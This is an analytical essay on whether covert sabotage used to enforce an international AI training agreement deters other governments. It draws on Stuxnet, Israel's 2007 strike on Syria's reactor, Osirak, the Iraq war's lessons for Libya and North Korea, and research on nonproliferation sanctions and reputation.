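Secrecy protects the agreement only if the enforcer hides the violation as well as the sabotage. If a forbidden training run becomes public and the sabotage does not, onlookers will think the violator went unpunished. Once a violation is widely known, the enforcer might as well reveal the sabotage.

The enforcer also has to know more than at least one of the onlookers. Hiding a violation can be worthwhile even if it keeps only one government from breaking the agreement too. Hiding violations would work better on governments with small intelligence services than on the United States or China.

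Finally, the case for secrecy requires one violation to be much better than two. This is reasonable for nuclear weapons and for a training run somewhat above the limit. It fails if the violator is close to superintelligence, because a single success could be the disaster the agreement is meant to prevent. In the model, E would then gain nothing by keeping B compliant while A carried on, and going public would spare it the effort of hiding. E would also have a strong reason to gather other governments against the project. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for less serious violations.

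### Secrecy and escalation

Secrecy might also protect an agreement by keeping its enforcement from starting a war. Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival powers hide their military interventions, and sometimes help to hide each other's, because both sides want to keep a small war small. That is harder when hawks at home demand retaliation or rivals misread each other's intentions, and secrecy helps with both problems. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes his remark that secrecy appeals to democratic leaders who want to protect themselves from "hawkish reactions". A rival that notices a secret operation can also see that its sponsor took care to avoid an open provocation.

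Carson's clearest case is the secret Soviet role in the Korean air war, which the United States knew about and kept quiet because an outraged public might have demanded a wider war. In the Spanish Civil War, Winter-Levy recounts, Nazi Germany tracked secret Soviet involvement and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening the hawks in France and Britain. John Schuessler notes in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) that Carson's explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions in the book.

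Secrecy could decide whether an agreement between nuclear powers is enforced. Suppose that stopping a forbidden project is worth 5 to the United States, that a war with China is worth −100, and that an open attack on a Chinese data centre carries a 10 per cent risk of war. An open attack then has an expected value of −5, so the United States would not launch one. If covert sabotage would also stop the project but with a 2 per cent risk of war, its expected value is 3. Both governments would also have reasons to keep quiet afterwards.

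Schuessler doubts, however, that the argument extends to conflicts with very high stakes. He thinks the wars in the book stayed secret because the great powers could accept losing them, and says the same logic would not hold in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson replies that leaders can stumble into a large war that none of them wants, and that they use secrecy because they fear losing control. That is a good answer when both sides would rather lose the dispute than fight a large war over it, but it does not help when one side thinks losing would be worse.

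A government might well consider superintelligence vital, as MAIM's supporters expect, and it would then be unlikely to accept the loss of its own project quietly. Secrecy should help most to prevent escalation when the violation is moderate, such as a training run that exceeds the limit but that nobody expects to produce superintelligence.

Secrecy is also harder to keep when the target is a private company. The Soviet and American governments could keep the air war quiet because the pilots were under military orders. An engineer at an AI company isn't under such orders and can tell a journalist if they suspect sabotage. Winter-Levy points out that open-source investigators and commercial satellite images have also made covert action harder to hide. If the sabotage is exposed, leaders on both sides could face the public anger that secrecy was supposed to spare them.

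This kind of secrecy only has to keep the public from knowing. In Korea, the rival government knew what was being hidden from the public. An enforcer worried only about escalation could deny an act of sabotage in public but tell the leaders of other member states about it in private. Those leaders would learn that violators get punished, without an angry public pushing for war. But if the sabotage had only delayed the project, they would also learn that a rival was still trying to build a forbidden system, which Carnegie and Carson's enforcer would want to hide from them.

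## What other governments learned from Stuxnet and the strike on Syria's reactor

Whether secret punishment deters other states depends on what they find out, how soon, and how they interpret it. Two attacks on nuclear programmes help test this. According to press reports that rely on officials and participants, the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Although an air raid is not covert sabotage, Israel hid its role in this one for more than ten years.

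To be deterred by either attack, other governments had to learn four things: the violation, the punishment, the reason for it, and that the same would happen to them. Everybody knew that Iran was enriching uranium, because the UN Security Council had passed resolutions demanding that it stop, but nobody outside could see the Stuxnet attack. Newspapers reported the bombing in Syria within days, but very few people knew what the target was.

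### What Iran's engineers believed

Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. By some estimates, up to 10 per cent break in ordinary use. Around 2008, engineers at Iran's Natanz plant noticed that theirs were failing more often, perhaps at a rate above 20 per cent. Machines spun out of control and exploded while the instruments showed nothing unusual. According to *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025), which draws on journalists who investigated the Stuxnet operation, the Iranians could not tell whether the cause was bad parts, incompetence or sabotage. They shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired nuclear scientists.

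The saboteurs tried to hide the cause of the centrifuge failures from the Iranians. Stuxnet, which they released in 2006 or 2007, altered the speed of the centrifuges and falsified the readings. One participant later told The New York Times that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". Another told The Washington Post that they wanted to spread the damage over time, because wholesale destruction would have let the Iranians work out what had happened.

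A doubled failure rate is hard to miss in a plant with thousands of machines, so the engineers knew something was wrong. But a bad batch of parts could also have doubled the rate, so they could not conclude from the failures alone that the plant had been sabotaged.

Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program, but while the operation was going well it could not coerce the Iranians, because they did not know that anyone was sabotaging it. The sabotage also came with no demands, unlike the sanctions that Iran openly faced.

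Other governments knew even less. They could see that Iran was enriching uranium against the Security Council's wishes and that, apart from sanctions, it appeared unharmed. Any government that counted violations and punishments, like the onlooker in the earlier table, would have recorded Iran as getting away with it.

### From the worm's escape to the newspapers

A programming error let the worm escape from Natanz in the summer of 2010 and spread to computers in several countries. Computer security experts in Belarus found it and traced it to Iran. The saboteurs had written it to delete itself in 2012, so without the error the operation might have ended unnoticed.

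Stuxnet's exposure did not end the operation at once. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (The New York Times, 2012) reports that President Obama's officials considered suspending the attacks, but he ordered them to continue. A week later, a newer version temporarily brought down 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 centrifuges, according to RFE/RL's summary of the newspaper's account.

Iran at first denied any damage and said its experts had caught the worm before it could have an effect, according to CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges*. It admitted only that the worm had reached employees' computers at a different site, the Bushehr power station, eWeek's *Iran Blames Malware for Causing Nuclear Program Problems* reported. In November 2010, Iran temporarily halted most of its enrichment, and outsiders did not know why.

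On 29 November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told a press conference that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". He did not name Stuxnet, and he said Iran's experts had solved the problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus* describes the statement as Iran's first acknowledgement that a computer attack had affected the centrifuges.

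Iran first said that Stuxnet had done no damage, and Ahmadinejad then said that it had affected a "limited number" of centrifuges. The highest estimate is about 1,000, which the New York Times described as a fifth of the plant's centrifuges. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* inferred a similar number from the removal of centrifuges. The Institute thought the timing of the removal fitted a statement about when the attack had happened by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. It concluded that the worm may have set Iran back "at least for a while". Vićić and colleagues say that Stuxnet disabled the enrichment programme for less than a year.

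In early June 2012, two newspapers attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The New York Times cited participants in the operation, which was code-named Olympic Games. The Washington Post cited officials, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012).

Five or six years after the operation began, a foreign government could now know the first three of the four things on the list. It learned them through a coding mistake and officials who talked, not through a deliberate warning. The news was also not very frightening. The dissenting government from earlier values racing alone at 12 and holding back at 10. If it were certain that an enforcer would sabotage its project, but expected a delay of less than a year, which it counts as a loss of 1, breaking the agreement would still be worth 11, more than the 10 from holding back.

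### Whether the hidden sabotage helped to bring Iran to talks

Vićić and colleagues think Stuxnet achieved more than its physical damage suggests. They argue that sanctions were what coerced Iran, but that the sabotage made its leaders doubt their scientists could ever succeed, so holding out seemed less worthwhile and a deal with sanctions relief more attractive.

They support this with a model of two states. A government wants to complete a project whose true chance of success is *b*, but it sees only a signal of that chance. If a rival secretly sabotages the project, the signal falls to *b*/(1 + γ), where γ measures how badly the sabotage distorts the government's view. The rival also threatens sanctions, and the government gives up if the project no longer looks worth the sanctions.

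Suppose the project is worth 100 and the sanctions would cost 30, so that a government that judges its chance of success accurately gives up when that chance is below 30 per cent. Suppose also that sabotage halves the apparent chance (γ = 1). How well the sabotage works then depends on how likely the government thought it was beforehand that the rival could carry it out.

| Government's belief that its rival can sabotage it | If the rival does, the government gives up when its true chance is below | If the rival does not, it gives up when its true chance is below |
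|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

Hidden sabotage works best on a government that has never considered that it might be sabotaged. In the top row, it deters projects that had a better than even chance of success. In the bottom row, it gains almost nothing over sanctions alone, because the government gives bad news less weight. The right-hand column shows that a government that suspects sabotage also gives less weight to failures that sabotage didn't cause, so it persists with projects it would otherwise have dropped.

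The model probably makes sabotage look slightly more effective than it is, because it keeps the government's suspicion constant after a disappointing result. That suspicion should rise, as the engineers' did after the failed training run. If every chance of success was equally likely at the start, accounting for this lowers the 50 in the middle row to 45.

The history fits the model loosely. Before 2007, Iran showed little interest in negotiating over its programme. It held secret talks with Obama's officials during the sabotage, entered negotiations with six world powers in 2011, and in 2015 signed a deal that removed most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. But the worm became public in 2010, so for most of that period the Iranians knew their engineers had not been to blame. Sanctions are an obvious alternative explanation, and Vićić and colleagues acknowledge that nobody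 can know whether the talks would have started without Stuxnet.

Iran's later behaviour suggests that sabotage stopped discouraging it once it expected to be attacked. After a fire at the Natanz nuclear site in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel, whose defence minister replied that not every event in Iran was necessarily Israel's doing. After a blackout there in 2021, Iranian politicians again suspected sabotage. Nobody seems to have blamed the engineers, and the foreign minister promised to fill the plant with better centrifuges.

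The model has only two players, so it doesn't include a third state. It also leaves out physical damage, and with it the fear of losing a project, which is supposed to deter onlookers. But it does suggest that a government that reads about sabotage against another state moves down the table. It has more reason to fear an attack and less reason to give up when its own project goes badly.

### A reactor in the desert

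Syria hid its violation much better than Iran did. American intelligence agencies began to collect signs of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea in 2001. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press briefing by unnamed officials, they say that they judged the contacts to be probably nuclear by 2003 and had an approximate location by 2005. They had satellite pictures of the building but could not tell what it was for, because the Syrians had disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof. Outsiders knew that the two countries worked together on ballistic missiles, but the nuclear side had long been unclear, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes.

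*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that in March 2007 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied about three dozen photographs taken inside the building from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was out of his lodgings in Vienna. The photographs confirmed that the building held a reactor, which closely resembled the North Korean one at Yongbyon, and showed North Korean workers on the site.

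Israel told the United States about the Syrian reactor in April. In June the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, visited Washington and urged President Bush to bomb it, arguing that an American strike would also dissuade Iran from pursuing its own nuclear programme. Bush declined and proposed an ultimatum to Syria instead, partly because US intelligence agencies had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

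Israel then acted alone. Shortly after midnight on 6 September, eight aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the site and killed at least ten workers. Israel had chosen the smallest of its air raid plans and meant to say nothing afterwards. Psychologists who had studied Bashar al-Assad, the Syrian president, advised that he might not retaliate if he could pretend that nothing important had happened. Israeli officials called this his "zone of denial". *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (Heller, 2018) reports that the pre-mission briefing stated that nobody should attribute the operation to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war.

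Olmert had wanted a strike both to destroy the reactor and to warn Iran. When Israel struck alone, it destroyed the reactor but gave up most of the warning for fear of war, as the escalation argument for secrecy would predict.

Syria also hid what Israel had bombed, because it could not accuse Israel of destroying a reactor without admitting to having one. Its news agency reported that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions in an empty area. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations maintained that they had bombed nothing. Syrian crews cleared the wreckage at night or under tarpaulins, blew up what was left on 10 October, and buried the site.

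### Who knew, and when

Several governments learned the truth long before the public did.

| Audience | How and when it learned what Israel had bombed |
|---|---|
| North Korea | It had helped to build the reactor, and a senior delegation visited Syria soon after the strike |
| United States | From Israel in April 2007; Olmert telephoned Bush after the strike |
| Britain | Israel informed its intelligence service, MI6, before the strike |
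| Egypt and Jordan | From Israel, after the strike |
| Russia | Olmert flew to Moscow to explain |
| Turkey | From Olmert on 23 October 2007 |
| The public, and governments without a source | From the United States on 24 April 2008 |

Most of the governments in the table learned of the strike from Israel, not from their own spies, so the table gives only limited support to the view that the governments that matter find out anyway. Israel chose whom to tell based on who could help to keep the peace. It asked its neighbours not to comment in public and hoped that Turkey would sound out Assad about peace talks. Makovsky does not describe any of these briefings as a warning about the listener's own nuclear plans.

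Iran, the government Olmert had most wanted to impress, is missing from the list, but it may still have learned early. Israeli officials believed that General Mohammed Suleiman, a main contact with Iran, was one of the few Syrians who knew about the reactor. If he told Iran's leaders, they would have understood the strike months before the rest of the world did.

Everyone else went seven and a half months without an explanation for the bombing in Syria. Foreign newspapers blamed Israel within days, but a government could as easily have attributed the raid to Israel's quarrels with Syria over Lebanon or Hezbollah as to enforcing a nuclear rule. A similar delay would matter more in AI. Open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by only a few months, so a government that had to wait seven months for an explanation could decide whether to break the agreement before getting one.

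### Why the United States spoke in April 2008

On 24 April 2008, American officials briefed Congress and the press. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) called Syria's reactor "damaged beyond repair" without mentioning who had damaged it. Anonymous officials at the press briefing named Israel and said the United States had not approved the strike.

Bush explained the timing of the disclosure five days later, in the White House's *Press Conference by the President* (2008). His government had kept quiet because early disclosure might have provoked Syrian retaliation or a wider confrontation, and it now thought this risk had fallen. He said he wanted North Korea to understand that "we may know more about you than you think" and to declare all its nuclear activities. He also wanted Iran "and the world" to see how destabilising nuclear proliferation in the Middle East would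 be, and that such programmes can exist without anybody knowing. He therefore wanted other countries to help enforce the Security Council's resolutions on Iranian enrichment. The disclosure was also meant to add to the pressure on Syria over Iraq, Lebanon and Hamas.

The president named both North Korea and Iran but did not tell either that its facilities might be next. His message to North Korea was about American intelligence, and his message about Iran was largely for the states that were supposed to enforce the sanctions. The closest thing to a threat came from the senior official at the earlier briefing, who said that the United States could not allow the most dangerous regimes to acquire the most dangerous weapons. The administration was disclosing a violation, and the strike that punished it came up mainly because reporters already knew about it.

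The officials had hoped that North Korea would give a fuller account of its programmes in the disarmament talks then under way. When a reporter asked on 1 May whether it had responded, the White House spokesman was not aware of any specific response (*Press Briefing by Tony Fratto*, 2008). One week is too short to show whether North Korea would respond.

One reason for the secrecy was that some Israeli officials thought discussing the raid could still trigger a Syrian attack, as Krieger reported in The Jerusalem Post. Syria did not retaliate militarily after the disclosure, but by then it had had months to bury the evidence, and Israel still refused to comment. This shows that a late disclosure by an ally was safe, though an immediate boast by Israel might not have been.

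### Why Israel spoke in March 2018

Israel confirmed the strike on 21 March 2018, and its ministers presented it as a warning. Yisrael Katz, the intelligence minister, wrote that the strike sent "a clear message" that Israel would never let countries like Iran, which threaten its existence, have nuclear weapons, according to WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018). Avigdor Liberman, the defence minister, said that Israel's enemies had become more motivated but Israel had become stronger, and that everyone in the Middle East should take note. Bachner's *Ministers threaten Iran as details of 2007 strike on Syria emerge* quotes other politicians making similar statements. None of them addressed North Korea, though it had helped to build the reactor.

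The decision to publish seems to have had other causes, though the military would not explain it. In *Behind Military Censor's decision to authorize publication of reactor bombing*, Zitun traces it to petitions to Israel's High Court, whose judges had begun to hint that the ban should end, and to the memoirs that Olmert and his former defence minister, Ehud Barak, wanted to publish. A committee of ministers approved the two books. A security official told Zitun that apart from this committee, politicians had no part in the decision and only heard about it. The army even delayed publication until two large exercises were over, to avoid sending Syria the wrong message.

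So the ministers attached their warning to a disclosure that lawyers and authors had brought about. Iran could still take the warning seriously, but the episode is poor evidence that Israel had planned all along to reveal the strike in order to deter others. An enforcer that wanted to use its old secrets this way would have to wait for a convenient moment, which in this case came ten and a half years after the strike.

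The warning was also narrow. The chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, said the message in 2007, as in 1981 when Israel openly bombed a reactor in Iraq, was that Israel would not tolerate construction that could threaten its existence. Lawfare points out that Israel has never given a public legal justification for the Syrian strike. A government that does not threaten Israel could conclude that the warning did not apply to it. The enforcer of an AI agreement would have to make clear that it punishes every forbidden project, including those of states it has no quarrel with.

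### What other governments did next

Neither Makovsky nor Vićić and colleagues identify a third government that began, stopped or hid a nuclear programme because of Stuxnet or the Syrian strike. There are hints about two governments, but these can be explained in other ways.

North Korea is the better documented case. It lost a reactor customer in Syria, but officials at the April 2008 briefing said that its missile cooperation with both Syria and Iran continued. After Stuxnet, it had reason to wonder whether its own failures were caused by sabotage. Only one of the first eight tests of one of its missiles succeeded, and Kim Jong-un, its leader, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was responsible. Vićić and colleagues contrast his treatment of his scientists with what happened at Natanz. Instead of firing them, Kim built them apartment towers and gave one a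 piggyback ride, and the missiles eventually worked. Experts disagree about whether the United States ever tried to sabotage the missiles, but the possibility alone may have led North Korea to excuse its failures and keep going. However, it already had nuclear weapons and badly wanted missiles to carry them, so it might have kept going anyway.

Iran saw the strike on Syria's reactor before it became the known victim of Stuxnet. It was still enriching uranium and developing ballistic missiles in April 2008, according to an intelligence official at the same briefing. Makovsky mentions a fortified Iranian site deep underground near the city of Qom. The open attack on Iraq's reactor in 1981 had already given Iran a reason to build underground, so the site isn't clear evidence of a lesson from Syria, whose reactor stood in a building on the surface. If Iran did learn from Syria, it seems to have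 learned to protect its programme better rather than to give it up.

Other states may have drawn a similar conclusion. Vićić and colleagues call Stuxnet a warning and a template, and say it led governments to invest in both cyber defence and cyberattack. A chapter by Frank Cilluffo and two colleagues in *Cyberspace and National Security* (Siboni, 2014), first published in 2012, reports that dozens of countries were expanding their cyber capabilities and that Iran was investing heavily. This fits the claim, though countries had many other reasons to expand these capabilities. An AI agreement would suffer if the main lesson governments took from the first known act of sabotage to enforce it was to guard their data centres.

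### What would settle the point

A government that never starts a nuclear weapons programme leaves few traces, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that the attacks deterred nobody. Suppose that five governments were considering a nuclear weapon, that news of an attack on another country had a 20 per cent chance of dissuading each of them, and that historians would find a record of half of such decisions. Each government would then have a 10 per cent chance of leaving visible evidence, and there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of them did. If the attacks had deterred nobody, historians would be certain to find no examples, so finding none is only about 1.7 times as likely in that case.

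The most useful evidence would be minutes or intelligence assessments in which a third government discussed the bombing in Syria or the failures at Natanz, made a decision about its own programme, and gave its reason. Without the reason, outsiders could not tell a government that stopped work in 2008 because it was short of money from one that stopped out of fear. Such papers are missing, and the files that Carnegie and Carson used come from the enforcer's side.

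The date of a decision would matter as much as the reason for it, because Israel told some governments about the strike and not others. If records showed that Egypt or Turkey shelved a nuclear plan between the autumn of 2007 and April 2008 because of the strike, that would be good evidence that a punishment can deter governments that learn of it privately. A similar decision after April 2008 would show only that a punishment can deter once it is public. Stuxnet could have deterred a third government before the summer of 2010 only if that government had learned of the sabotage from its own spies or from the saboteurs.

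## Do governments change course because another was punished?

Hiding a punishment weakens general deterrence only if other governments would have reacted to a punishment they could see. The attacks at Natanz and in the Syrian desert are a poor test of whether they would, because most governments learned what had happened late or never. Sanctions, wars and acknowledged air strikes are a better test because other governments knew about them at the time.

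### Sanctions and the programmes that never began

In the late 1970s the US Congress began passing laws that required penalties, such as the loss of American aid, for countries that broke certain nuclear rules. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested whether such penalties worked, using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He concluded that sanctions had failed to stop existing programmes but had deterred governments from starting new ones. These governments depended on the United States for trade and security, and so had the most to lose.

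A successful threat of sanctions is hard to see, because a government that never starts a programme never gets sanctioned. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and 14 of them depend heavily on the United States. Once the threat is credible, 12 of the 14 never start. The other two misjudge the risk, start, and give up when the sanctions arrive. The six that depend on nobody start and continue despite the sanctions. Anyone who looks only at the sanctions that Washington imposed will count two successes in eight cases, or 25 per cent, and will miss the 12 governments that the threat deterred.

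An AI agreement would have the same problem. A list of the governments an enforcer had sabotaged would include only those it had failed to deter, so even a successful policy would look like a failure if judged by that list.

According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. If that means 11 and 2, the rate fell from about one every two years to about one every seventeen. Besides sanctions, the causes included the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, and the tighter rules that exporters of nuclear technology adopted a few years later. Several of the keenest governments had also already made their attempt.

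That is why the comparison between dependent and independent countries matters. It also has a weakness, because the countries that depend most on the United States are often its allies, and a protected ally has less need of nuclear weapons. But South Korea and Taiwan started nuclear weapons programmes in the early 1970s despite American protection, so protection alone does not explain the pattern.

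Miller's result is good evidence that governments respond to a penalty they know about, but weaker evidence that they respond to seeing it used on another state. An enforcer that acts in secret gives up that second effect. The United States wrote its penalties into law and began to apply them regularly at about the same time, so his data cannot easily separate governments that read the law from governments that watched the cases. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, concludes from American policy towards Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. This suggests that some governments started programmes because they thought nobody would punish them. Either an earlier example or a clearer law might have corrected that mistake.

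In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller later added that a threat deters only if the government believes it can escape the penalty by behaving well. He thought the United States had damaged this belief, for example by keeping sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, and by reimposing them on Iran in 2018 while Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. One reviewer of Miller's work for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, wondered whether Congress could sustain its role when each American party is tempted to drop the other's agreements. The same doubt would apply to any AI agreement that depended on the United States to enforce it.

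In an AI agreement, the closest equivalent to dependence is the need for imported chips. An embargo announced in advance might deter a government that buys its chips from members of the coalition, without any sabotage. Sabotage would then have to deter the governments that make their own chips or have stockpiled enough. These governments resemble the insulated regimes that sanctions did not deter, so Miller's findings give little reason to expect that seeing another state punished would deter them.

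### Whether states judge one another by past conduct

Political scientists have long disagreed about the broader question of whether a state's behaviour in one dispute changes what others expect of it in the next. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), and Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), both doubt that it does. Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations during the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. In his account, they judged by the opponent's power and the interests at stake.

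Drawing on crises before the First World War, Mercer argues that people explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character and behaviour they welcome by its circumstances. A rival that stands firm can therefore earn a reputation for firmness, while an ally that does the same gets little credit. If the same holds for an AI agreement, sabotage by the United States would teach its rivals more than its friends.

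In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) answer that it is misleading to set reputation against interests, because other states infer a state's interests partly from its past conduct. They also object to studying decisions made during crises. If a reputation for firmness works, it does so mainly by preventing crises, and historians' lists of crises leave out the ones that were prevented. This is another form of Miller's selection problem.

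In data on conflicts between 1816 and 2001, countries that had backed down were more than twice as likely to face a new challenge in the following year as countries that had stood firm. Weakness probably explains part of the difference, since a weak country is more likely both to back down and to attract challengers, and statistical controls for power are never perfect.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo continued the argument in the online magazine War on the Rocks, where they pointed to related findings, for example that countries that keep their alliance commitments get better terms from later partners. A critic replied that a state's record probably does influence its adversaries, but that the history of American threats does not support the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The critic was writing about compellence, which means making a state change what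 it is already doing. An onlooker in an AI agreement only needs to be deterred from starting a violation, and Miller found that penalties work at that stage.

Even the kind of onlooker that Press describes would learn something from open sabotage. Suppose it judges from the enforcer's present interests that there is an 80 per cent chance the enforcer would want to stop a forbidden project, and a 50 per cent chance that the enforcer has the skill to do so. It then puts the risk of sabotage at 40 per cent. If it sees the enforcer ruin another country's project, it may learn nothing about the enforcer's will, but it no longer doubts the skill, and its estimate rises towards 80 per cent. The literature on reputation is mostly about resolve, but with sabotage, skill is the greater unknown. Doubts about reputations for resolve therefore only partly justify keeping sabotage secret.

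Reputations also seem to carry over best between similar disputes. In a 1997 review of the research, Paul Huth thought they mattered most when they came from conduct in the same region or towards the same adversary. Cases under an AI agreement would be more closely linked than most, because every violator would break the same rules and face the same enforcer.

Separatism is a closer parallel, because a single government may face many possible challengers, much as the chain store did. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) used data on all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002, and found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate one group when the country contained many other ethnic groups and when the land that might later come into dispute was valuable. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite evidence that governments which make concessions to separatists are more likely to face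 further challenges than those which refuse. Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* added laboratory experiments with undergraduates and studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. In her reading, Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities the consequences of trying to secede.

Later research has weakened the case. *SDM*, a newer dataset of self-determination movements, corrects a selection bias in earlier lists and covers many more movements. A repeat of Walter's test with this data found no support for the claim that governments refuse concessions because other challengers are waiting. Bormann and Savun have since tried to defend the theory by specifying when it should hold. The dispute is mostly about why governments fight. An enforcer cares more about whether the groups that watch are discouraged, and Walter's critics have done less to overturn that part of the theory.

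### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had helped Iraq build near Baghdad. Israel announced the attack the next day, and its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Israel would not allow its enemies to develop weapons of mass destruction. Other governments could hardly have been better informed about the punishment, who carried it out and why.

Governments disagreed about whether Iraq had committed a violation before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections of the reactor, and the UN Security Council condemned the raid. A government could conclude that belonging to the treaty had not protected Iraq.

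After the raid on Osirak, Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the programme in detail, concluded in 2011 that the attack turned a drifting effort into a determined and secret one. The raid also failed to deter Iran, Libya and Syria, which all pursued nuclear work in secret over the next 25 years. Syria, which borders Israel, began building a reactor with North Korean help about twenty years after the raid.

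Even so, Syria had probably taken note of the 1981 raid on Osirak. Iraq had bought its reactor openly from France, while Syria got help from an isolated supplier, declared nothing to inspectors and put a false roof on the building. Syria would have had reasons to hide a weapons project anyway, so the raid doesn't fully explain the secrecy. Still, it seems to have expected an attack and thought it could avoid one by keeping the project secret.

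Horschig warns in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, a study of force and sabotage against nuclear programmes, that a state that wanted a bomb for its own security may want it even more after an attack. She agrees with Miller that sanctions have deterred governments from starting programmes but have not stopped active ones.

### What Libya and North Korea took from the invasion of Iraq

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely in the mistaken belief that its weapons programmes were still active. Libya and North Korea, which both had secret nuclear work under way, watched the Iraqi government fall within weeks.

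Libyan officials approached Britain just before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The timing suggests that Libya feared being attacked too, but it had also spent years trying to escape sanctions, and in 1999 it had handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argued in 2005 that American pressure on Libya succeeded when Washington combined credible force with limited demands and real concessions, after cruder pressure in the 1980s had failed.

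North Korea moved closer to nuclear weapons after the invasion of Iraq. It had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, before the invasion, so the war cannot explain that decision. But in April its foreign ministry declared that Iraq's fate showed the need for a strong deterrent, and in October 2006 the country tested a nuclear device. Miller adds that Washington had abandoned the 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme, after delaying many of the promised benefits. North Korea had also cheated by secretly starting to enrich uranium.

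Libya and North Korea saw the same war from different positions. Much of Libya's centrifuge equipment was still in crates, and the interception had shown that others knew what it was buying. Libya also had an offer worth taking. North Korea already had plutonium, so it was closer to a weapon, and it had less to gain from giving up its program. Its artillery could also reach Seoul, which made an invasion far more dangerous for the United States.

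In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, eight years after he had traded his weapons programmes for sanctions relief and informal assurances about his security. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya had been tricked into disarming before an invasion. The intervention had nothing to do with nuclear rules, but it changed the lesson other governments could draw from Libya's disarmament.

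### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran are the largest open use of force against a nuclear programme so far. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment sites. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger war, whose opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Several ceasefires failed, and the war was still going on in early December.

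Iran is the target, so its reaction is evidence about specific deterrence, meaning whether punishment deters the state punished. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, a study by the Israeli institute INSS, reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister. A year later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran's leaders were debating whether to keep the pre-war nuclear doctrine and had made no new decision, according to Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026). Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) describes growing calls to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader.

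Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which benefits if foreign governments fear that more attacks will drive it to build a bomb. Iran's conduct on inspections is stronger evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency took the matter to the UN Security Council in the autumn (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 18 November that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station and that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be unwise (Haberler, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'da NPT'den çekilme çağrılarını akıllıca bulmadı*, 2026, in Turkish).

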